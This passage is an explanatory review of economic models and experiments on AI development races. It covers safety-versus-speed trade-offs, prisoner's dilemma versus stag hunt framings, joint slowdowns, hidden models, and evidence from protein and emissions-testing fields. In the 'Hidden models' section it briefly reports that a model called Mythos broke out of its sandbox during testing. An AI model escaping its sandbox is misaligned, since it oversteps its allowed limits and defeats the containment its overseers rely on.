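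One exception is the last row of the table, where skill and enmity both matter little and making everything public is safer than letting each team know only its own capability. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but when teams know only their own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

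Later research has made the result about information less one-sided. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that rivals who learn that they are close in capabilities compete harder, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge of capabilities also prevents dangerous races that a competitor would start because it wrongly believed it was behind. AI companies know roughly where they stand from public benchmarks, but they keep their best models secret for months, so this mistake is quite possible.

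### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Armstrong models a single race between teams with fixed capabilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, as in the worked example, and the role of the number of firms. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

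The first case is fragmentation, in which more firms share the same total resources. Each firm moves some of its resources from safety to speed, which raises both total speed and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives.

The more surprising result is that firms race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This happens above a critical number of firms, because competition makes the winner's system so unsafe. With fewer firms, one that achieves AGI can expect to gain. In an interview published by her university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe just the same, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

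Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and that every company loses 4 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Any winner has a 25% chance of causing one. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so a company with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build it, a company that stays out can expect −1. If it enters and has an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.375 − 1 = −0.625, which is still a loss but a smaller one.

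The size of the catastrophe makes no difference to this choice. If the loss were 8 instead of 4, staying out would be worth −2 and entering −1.625, so entering would still be better by 0.375. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of when rivals deploy AGI. Each player bears the shared loss whichever option it chooses, so the loss cancels out of the decision. If this were generally true, it would be useless to convince companies that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought.

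But the loss cancels out only when a company's own choice doesn't change the total risk. In the worked example, a lab that slows down makes its own wins safer and also wins less often. If a catastrophe is four times as bad for each of two labs as a safe win is good, the equilibrium risk drops from 33% to 9%. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make companies build AI more carefully, even if it doesn't stop them from building it.

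According to UChicago Harris, the negative-value result helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such a company may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because they would relieve the pressure to keep up. But an observer can't learn much from the warnings alone, because a company that expected a large profit from AGI and only wanted to look responsible could issue the same ones.

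In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A firm acting alone can also get its rivals to slow down if it can convincingly commit to a slower pace itself.

The same is true of the worked example. If one of two labs could bind itself to spend 28% on speed instead of 33%, the other's best reply would be 32%, and the risk would fall from 33% to 30%. The expected payoff would rise from 0.333 to 0.337 for the lab that bound itself and to 0.363 for the other, so each would prefer the other to make the promise. The promise also has to be hard to break, because once the second lab has settled on 32%, the first would do best to go back to 33%. Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped in 2026, was too easy to break.

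### Which assumptions do the work

The worked example is simple enough to change one assumption at a time. The table shows the winner's risk under each change.

| Assumption | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| A rival's safe win is worth half as much as one's own | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| A rival's safe win is worth 80% as much as one's own | 9% | 12% | 14% |
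| The odds depend on the square of each lab's speed | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Safety work adds a fifth as much speed as capability work | 17% | 25% | 31% |

The second and third rows change the enmity. They also apply to labs that get nothing from a rival's safe win but fear a catastrophe, because the results depend on the gap between those two outcomes. The second row's figures apply if a catastrophe is as bad as winning safely is good, and the third row's apply if it is four times as bad. All the models therefore predict less danger if companies would be fairly content to see a competitor succeed. Someone who thinks the other company's leaders can't be trusted with AGI would be far from content, and several founders have given this distrust as their reason for starting a company.

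In the fourth row, the race is more decisive, so a lab twice as fast as its rival wins four times in five instead of two in three. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The market for agents is not very decisive, because a slightly better product wins some customers but seldom all of them, and rivals usually catch up within months. It would become much more decisive if AI that improves itself let a small lead grow until nobody could close it.

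*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that any AGI race is winner-takes-all. Even if the winner's system does what the winner intends, people could still misuse AGI, states could go to war to prevent a rival from getting it, and people could gradually lose control. If so, winning is worth less than racers think. But racers act on what they believe, so this argument makes the race less dangerous only if they accept it.

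The earlier rows assume that every hour spent on safety is an hour lost to speed. The last row allows for safety work that also adds speed, such as making a model follow instructions reliably. If each unit of safety work adds a fifth as much speed as a unit of capability work, the risk with two labs is halved. If it adds a third as much, the risk disappears, because two competing labs then have no reason to cut safety work. The share needed to remove the risk rises with the number of competitors, reaching 44% for five labs.

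Competition can also encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. These mistakes cost the agencies money, so an agency that makes fewer of them has lower costs and takes business from the others. As a result, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, which is the reverse of what happens in the race models.

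The supplier, by contrast, doesn't pay for the accidents in Tsoy's model, and it receives only part of the value of its safety work, through the fees it negotiates with the agencies. It may therefore invest too little in safety. If this carries over to the agent market, competition should encourage agent companies to put good controls in their harnesses, but the models they rent may get too little safety work.

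Tsoy's model covers small, frequent errors and leaves out catastrophes. Customers can reward a company for avoiding errors they notice, but hardly for preventing a disaster that would have been the first of its kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about drug makers, which compete fiercely to be first but still rarely skimp on safety. They need a regulator's approval before they can sell anything, and they face heavy liability and loss of reputation if a product does harm. Doctors and patients also prefer proven drugs. These pressures are all much weaker for AI companies, whose customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. The race models therefore fit rare, large harms better than everyday faults.

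All of these models also treat the race as one decision or a few. Newer models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), let firms change speed as they go. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back together, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). So secrecy, which usually makes Armstrong's race safer, could do harm in a longer race.

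### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. In this view, a company should build even if it is sure its rival won't, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone enforces it.

In another game, usually called a stag hunt, each player would hold back if it were sure the other would, and races only because it fears the other will. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this game a trust dilemma and argues that it better describes a race between states to build superintelligence, because such a race would be so dangerous.

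*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other. If neither side builds, both get 0. If one builds, it wins *W* with probability 1 − *q* and the other side loses the same amount, but with probability *q* both suffer a doom worth −*D*. If both build, each has an even chance of being the winner. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When that is negative, a player who trusts the other to pause would rather pause too. The switch happens at

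*q* = *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The switch comes at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, at 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and at 50% if the two are equal. The next table sets *W* to 1 and *D* to 9 and shows what a company can expect when the chance of doom is below or above 10%.

| What happens | Doom risk 5% | Doom risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| The company builds and its rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
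| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| The company pauses and its rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, the company should build whether or not its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it should do whatever its rival does, which makes it a stag hunt. The percentage at which one game becomes the other doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, so fear of what a rival would do with AGI can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

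That fear and the level of risk both affect how sure a company must be that its rival will pause. On the same figures, a company facing a 20% risk should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. At a 12% risk, just inside the stag hunt range, it would have to be 81% sure. That confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. If a company has four rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 66%.

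The argument also depends on how the people in charge weigh winning against doom. One commenter on the essay points out that a company head might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. For that person, winning could be nearly as good as doom is bad, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma up to a much higher risk of doom.

The worked example with *n* labs behaves like a prisoner's dilemma even when the labs greatly fear a catastrophe, because it concerns a different decision from the one in the essay. In the essay, technology fixes the risk and a company decides only whether to build, whereas in the worked example everyone builds and each lab decides how much care to take. A company could be sincerely willing to stop if the others stopped, and still test slightly less while they keep building. An agreement to stop building could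 then largely hold without penalties if each side could check on the other, but an agreement to test more thoroughly would need some penalty for cheating.

Nobody needs to know whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt to start looking for a remedy. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that every change to the payoffs or odds that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. The reverse isn't true, since a stag hunt may need only trust between the companies. Askell and her colleagues also point out that the problem gets worse when winning is worth far more than losing.

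### What people did in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the theory on people recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, matched in pairs. Each participant played a company racing for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

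Only a player who won the race could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk for that game (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who had moved Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

The game these payoffs create depends on the level of risk. Two players who always moved Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always moved Unsafe could expect 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, so there was no dilemma. At 60% they could expect 27, and at 90% only 7. If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, both of the higher-risk games would be stag hunts. When more flexible strategies are available, always moving Safe is never quite stable, because a player who moves Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats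 an always-Safe rival by half a step, at little risk.

People often moved Unsafe in all three games, 64% of the time with the 10% maximum and 56% with both the 60% and 90% maximums. Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypotheses that people would move Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict their moves. The data supported neither hypothesis.

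The higher rate in the 10% game is weak evidence that risk matters, because the researchers ran that game after the other two and with a different mix of people. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% game and 43% in the 90% game. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the games from the second round on were not statistically significant.

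After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just moved Unsafe. The models predict this spiral, in which one company's haste makes rushing more attractive to the next. But in another regression, which gave each pair of players its own baseline, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that were reckless from the start.

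The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, each step a player had fallen behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first moves (*p* = 0.113). It also applied only to players who had moved Safe in the previous round against a rival who had done the same. Among players who had just moved Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was that those in front were more likely to move Unsafe again. The idea is still plausible. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a lagging state holds back unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. It would take a new experiment,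 designed for the purpose, to show that falling behind makes people less careful.

The experiment also leaves out harm to rivals and bystanders, the problem that most worries people about AI, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant had a competitor, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Some people may just have wanted the higher payment that came with every Unsafe move. Companies are also influenced by boards, regulators, their reputation and staff who may resign, none of which affects a stranger playing for a few pounds.

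### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the original human players over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The human players chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

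People's play varied much more than any one model's. The researchers sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play, and human players appeared in all of them, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's moves.

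These rates don't measure how safe the models are in general, and small changes to the instructions can change them greatly. The team told some models that their company's chief executive liked or disliked risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, differences in measured risk tolerance had made almost no difference.

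It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only in a smaller model outside that group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each move, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%. The seven models may well understand the game better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

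Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which the human experiment had not done. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The *n*-lab model predicts a steady rise with each new competitor, and neither AI's rate followed that pattern. But the payoff for each move also changed with the number of players, and they ran only ten races for each combination of AI, risk level and group size, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

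## When rivals would do better to slow down together

A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could end the profits of all of them, so even a company that cares only about money has some reason for restraint. But a company that speeds up keeps the extra sales for itself and bears only part of the extra danger. The rest, called the hazard externality, falls on others. If three equal labs share the danger equally, each ignores two thirds of the loss that its own speed imposes on the industry, as well as any harm to the public.

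Some heads of AI companies say they would accept a joint slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Real companies watch one another and change speed, unlike the players in the one-shot race models. Whether they can slow down together without anyone forcing them depends on how dangerous racing is, how much they gain from progress, and how quickly each would notice another speeding up.

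### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). Safety, which includes both alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and the danger may rise as the gap widens. The firms care about a disaster only because it would permanently end both their profits.

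When a firm progresses at full speed, its own profits grow at a rate *α* and its rival's shrink at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow at *α* − *β* when both race. When both pace, they advance at speed *g*, stay level with safety and run no risk.

Suppose the firms start level with safety, discount future profits at 10% a year, and would see profits grow by 6% a year if both raced. Safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 3%, so each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

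1 / (0.10 − 0.03) = $14.29.

If both race, profits grow at 6%, but each year there is a hazard *λ* of a disaster that ends them. A dollar of yearly profit is then worth

1 / (0.10 − 0.06 + *λ*) = 1 / (0.04 + *λ*).

The two values are equal when *λ* is 0.03, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 3% a year. Below that, two firms that cared only about profit would choose to race. At 2% a year, for example, racing is worth $16.67, even with a 33% chance of disaster within 20 years.

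### Slowing together and slowing alone

A firm that drops from full speed to the speed of safety gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets back (1 − *g*)*β*, because the rival is no longer taking as much business from it. Slowing together therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), while slowing alone costs (1 − *g*)*α*. These two costs are the cutoffs between three regions:

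- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

If the danger rises with the gap, *λ* is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. The next table applies the cutoffs to the example, with *α* at 10% and *β* at 4%.

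| Yearly hazard if both race | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20.00 | $14.29 | Racing |
| 4% | $12.50 | $14.29 | Either |
| 6% | $10.00 | $14.29 | Pacing |

At a 4% hazard, both firms would be 14% better off pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the firm will race too. When the two are tied, the firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival just takes the lead. When the firm is ahead, it can stay level with safety until the rival catches up, but it would give up 5% a year in profit growth to avoid a 4% hazard. The rival reasons the same way, so both race.

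Fiercer competition greatly widens this trap. If *α* were 50% and *β* 44%, joint growth would still be 6%. Both firms would still prefer pacing above a 3% hazard, but the race could sustain itself until the hazard passed 25%.

The firms can also sustain pacing in this middle region if each threatens to race forever should the other ever speed up. The threat is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium, meaning that a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race. At a 4% hazard, a firm that broke away would end up with $12.50 instead of $14.29.

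Firms may also start too late. Technology that is already ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause, so the firms bear some risk while safety catches up. Two evenly matched firms would be willing to wait about two years at a 4% hazard and nearly five at 6%. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, both would rather keep racing. Faster safety progress shortens the wait and reduces what firms give up by pacing. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall from 3% and 5% to 1.2% and 2%.

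The example's growth rates are far below those of today's leading AI companies. The model requires joint profit growth to stay below the discount rate forever, so it can't be applied directly to a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year. While such growth lasts, slowing down costs much more than it does in the example.

### Hidden models

In the cases so far, each firm sees immediately when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hold back a new model for a fixed time before deploying it. The model brings in no profit and causes no danger until it is deployed, but a firm can race in secret during the delay and build a lead that its rival can't take back. If the rival then races in return, it does so too late to remove the whole gain.

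The longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard. In the example, it is about nine years at a 4% hazard and nine months at 3.1%, just above the lower cutoff. These limits are long because the example's profits grow slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times higher, the nine-year limit would shrink to eleven months. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay, and below the lower one, they won't pace even if they can see everything.

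Hiding models could therefore undermine a slowdown that looks successful from outside. In September 2026, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would spare the public some risks, but it would also give companies more time to get ahead unseen. An unreleased model isn't always harmless, either. Anthropic's Mythos broke out of its sandbox during testing.

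Faster news of a rival's behaviour usually helps. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, slow news can keep both firms racing forever, because a firm that stopped would fall far behind before its rival responded. But faster news can do harm when each firm suspects that the other may never stop. Suppose both have agreed to stop on a certain date. The faster the news, the less a firm risks by racing on until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If their 10% discount rate is yearly, the agreed date works when news takes more than 2.3 years on average and fails when news is faster. Stopping first in the hope that the rival follows is worthwhile only when news takes less than about seven months.

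A pause can also become harder to police as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. The follower gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas, which help less as the gap closes, so at first it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in under six months of secret work, leaving the leader less time to respond. As that time shrinks, the countries need closer monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

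### Three labs and a common rule

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also models a race between companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

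Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. A slower lab is therefore better prepared at each stage, but it also spends longer in each one. If there has been no catastrophe by the end, every lab keeps a business of equal value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A lab that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as the rival to win the prize.

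The common rule in the table sets one research share for all the labs, chosen to maximise their combined expected payoff.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
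| Three labs, common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the row for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulation that offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The other rows follow from these assumptions.

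Capability research continues even at a share of 0.06%, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. By the end of the 69 months, each lab's capability research uses about 1.7 times as much computing power as the whole lab had at the beginning.

Labs still need a limit on speed even if they put more computing power into safety. When every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs use all the rest for capability research and leave none for customers. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same share for safety. For the same reason, Gan expects that the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, won't slow the race.

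In the earlier break-even calculation, a rise of one seventh in every lab's risk cancelled the benefit of adding a more careful lab. Here, adding a third lab raises the risk by about two fifths, and adding a fourth raises it by less than a tenth.

### What makes the labs hurry

A lab that arrives a month earlier gets its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25% at the model's discount rate, and improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5%. The lab weighs this 2.75% gain against only a third of the hazard it adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals. So it will accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

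Under a common rule, the labs all arrive together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the decision takes the whole hazard into account. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25%, which is 8 percentage points less than a lab deciding alone would require. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that difference, and the hazard to others, which a lab deciding alone ignores, accounts for 0.5.

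This makes the externality look minor, but it also multiplies the effect of the contest, because each lab weighs the whole value of better odds against only a third of the danger. One way to see this is to remove each force in turn:

| Forces at work | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 75% |
| Contest only | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 6% |

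Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the possible reduction. Removing it after the externality accounts for only 39%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction and the externality for 35%.

The split depends heavily on how dangerous the race is to begin with. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk under racing, a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

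### Where the calibration fails

If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the 50% research share that Gan started from. With a nine-month takeoff, for example, a lab whose rivals used 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it could. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, the labs race at the maximum of 95% despite the short takeoff.

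The calibration also fails if the risk under racing is below about 11.8%, because the risk is then so small that impatience and the hazard externality push the labs past 50% even without a prize. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower, at 5% to 10%, but those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure for Gan's scenario should be higher.

The calibration also fails in two cases where waiting helps less. The AI Futures Project guessed that regulation based on risk assessments could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. The calibration would fail if the pause left the risk above about 49%. It also fails if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training new ones, because a slower takeoff prolongs the danger from models in use and so makes delay less useful.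 If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add to the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### One lab slows down

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% on its own. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the first lab's own cut, since the risk would fall to 61% even if the others didn't slow down. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

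The payoffs explain why a lab wouldn't do this voluntarily. The next table uses Gan's formulas, with a lab's payoff in the three-way race set to 1. In the last row, the lab that breaks the rule uses 8.4% of its computing power for capability research.

| Situation | A lab that holds back | A lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 1.0 |
| One holds back, two race | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| All three follow the common rule | 3.3 | – |
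| Two follow the rule, one breaks it | 1.5 | 5.6 |

If every lab followed a common rule, each lab's expected payoff would more than triple, but any one lab would do even better by breaking it. A lab that held back alone would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic promised on its own to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Limits on speed came in a second step, which needs coordination between companies. This fits Gan's results, because a company loses much less of its position in the race by allowing inspection than by slowing down.

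### What full openness would do

In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability research immediately. Every discovery would reach all the labs at once, so working faster would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning the prize. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each lab's research would bring every lab's arrival forward and raise the whole industry's danger in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to do more research would then face the same trade-off as the industry.

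Real companies fall well short of this ideal. Even a short delay before publication gives the discoverer a head start, and any research it keeps private restores a reason to race. Releasing a finished model's weights also reveals much less than publishing the methods behind it. Foreign rivals could use the published work without contributing any of their own. People could also misuse it, but the theoretical model leaves out that risk because it covers only the danger of losing control of AI. It also assumes that labs keep getting more computing power whatever they publish, but investors who pay for chips in the hope of a lasting lead might stop.

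Openness of this kind differs from knowing how capable one's rivals are. Such knowledge usually made Armstrong's one-shot race more dangerous, but it makes pacing easier to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other. A company that reveals its progress might therefore reassure its rivals if they can all agree on a pace, but frighten them into hurrying if they can't.

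### Where the two models agree and differ

In both models, profit alone can give companies a reason to want a joint slowdown, but wanting one isn't enough to get it. Waiting is useful in these models only because safety improves in the meantime. Both leave out most of what the public could lose in a catastrophe and most of what it could gain from better AI, so the pace that suits the companies may be too fast or too slow for everyone else.

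Models differ on whether companies can manage a slowdown by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain a slower pace without outside enforcement if the danger is great enough. In Gan's model, the labs keep racing at a 75% risk of catastrophe. The results differ mainly because Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't enforce a promise to slow down by threatening to respond if a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, but there are only two of them, and each knows exactly how dangerous the race is.

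Unlike Gan's labs, real companies have some ability to respond to each other. They can test a rival's new product within days of its release and speed up if it is better than they expected. But they can't see the models their rivals are using internally, and a company that wanted to break an agreement would start with those.

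## What competition has done to safety work in practice

The race models predict that a company takes less care because it has rivals. Proving this requires evidence that the same company would have tested longer, disclosed more or kept its word without rivals, so a short test or a broken promise isn't enough. Famous disasters seldom provide such evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, for example, blames the 737 Max disaster on pressure to catch up with Airbus, which it says led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. That may well be right, but nobody can observe how Boeing would have behaved without Airbus.

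Researchers have come closer to establishing the effects of competition in fields where they could compare thousands of similar decisions made under more and less of it. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and all of them have rivals, so conclusions drawn from its record depend more on interpretation.

### Fields where researchers have measured the effect

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who race to publish the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores each structure on measures such as the resolution of the underlying data, which scientists can't manipulate. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would earn. Structures near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) were 60% more likely to attract a race than those near the bottom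 (the 10th). Scientists finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three quarters of the others.

Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, since important proteins might be harder to work on, and the result barely changed. They also looked at federally funded teams whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These teams had less to gain from being first, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures fell less than other teams' as a protein's promise rose. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

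Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, which has cost an estimated $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. AI developers can also repair a rushed model, but customers may rely on it until somebody finds the fault, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

Companies also compete to please customers, some of whom want them to be less careful. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. A driver wants to pass, the station wants the driver's repair business, and the exhaust harms other people. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, each extra station amounted to passing one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

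Competition between testing stations raised pass rates for cars built before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to fake, but hardly at all for newer ones. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby. These differences suggest that stations cheated to keep customers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that carmakers also cheated more on emissions when they faced fiercer competition.

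New emissions stations in New York reacted to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. This casts some doubt on the expectation of some founders that a new company will be more careful than the old ones. The stations had no safety mission, but most new ones that failed did so within two years, and an AI start-up with few customers and a year's money in the bank is under some of the same pressure.

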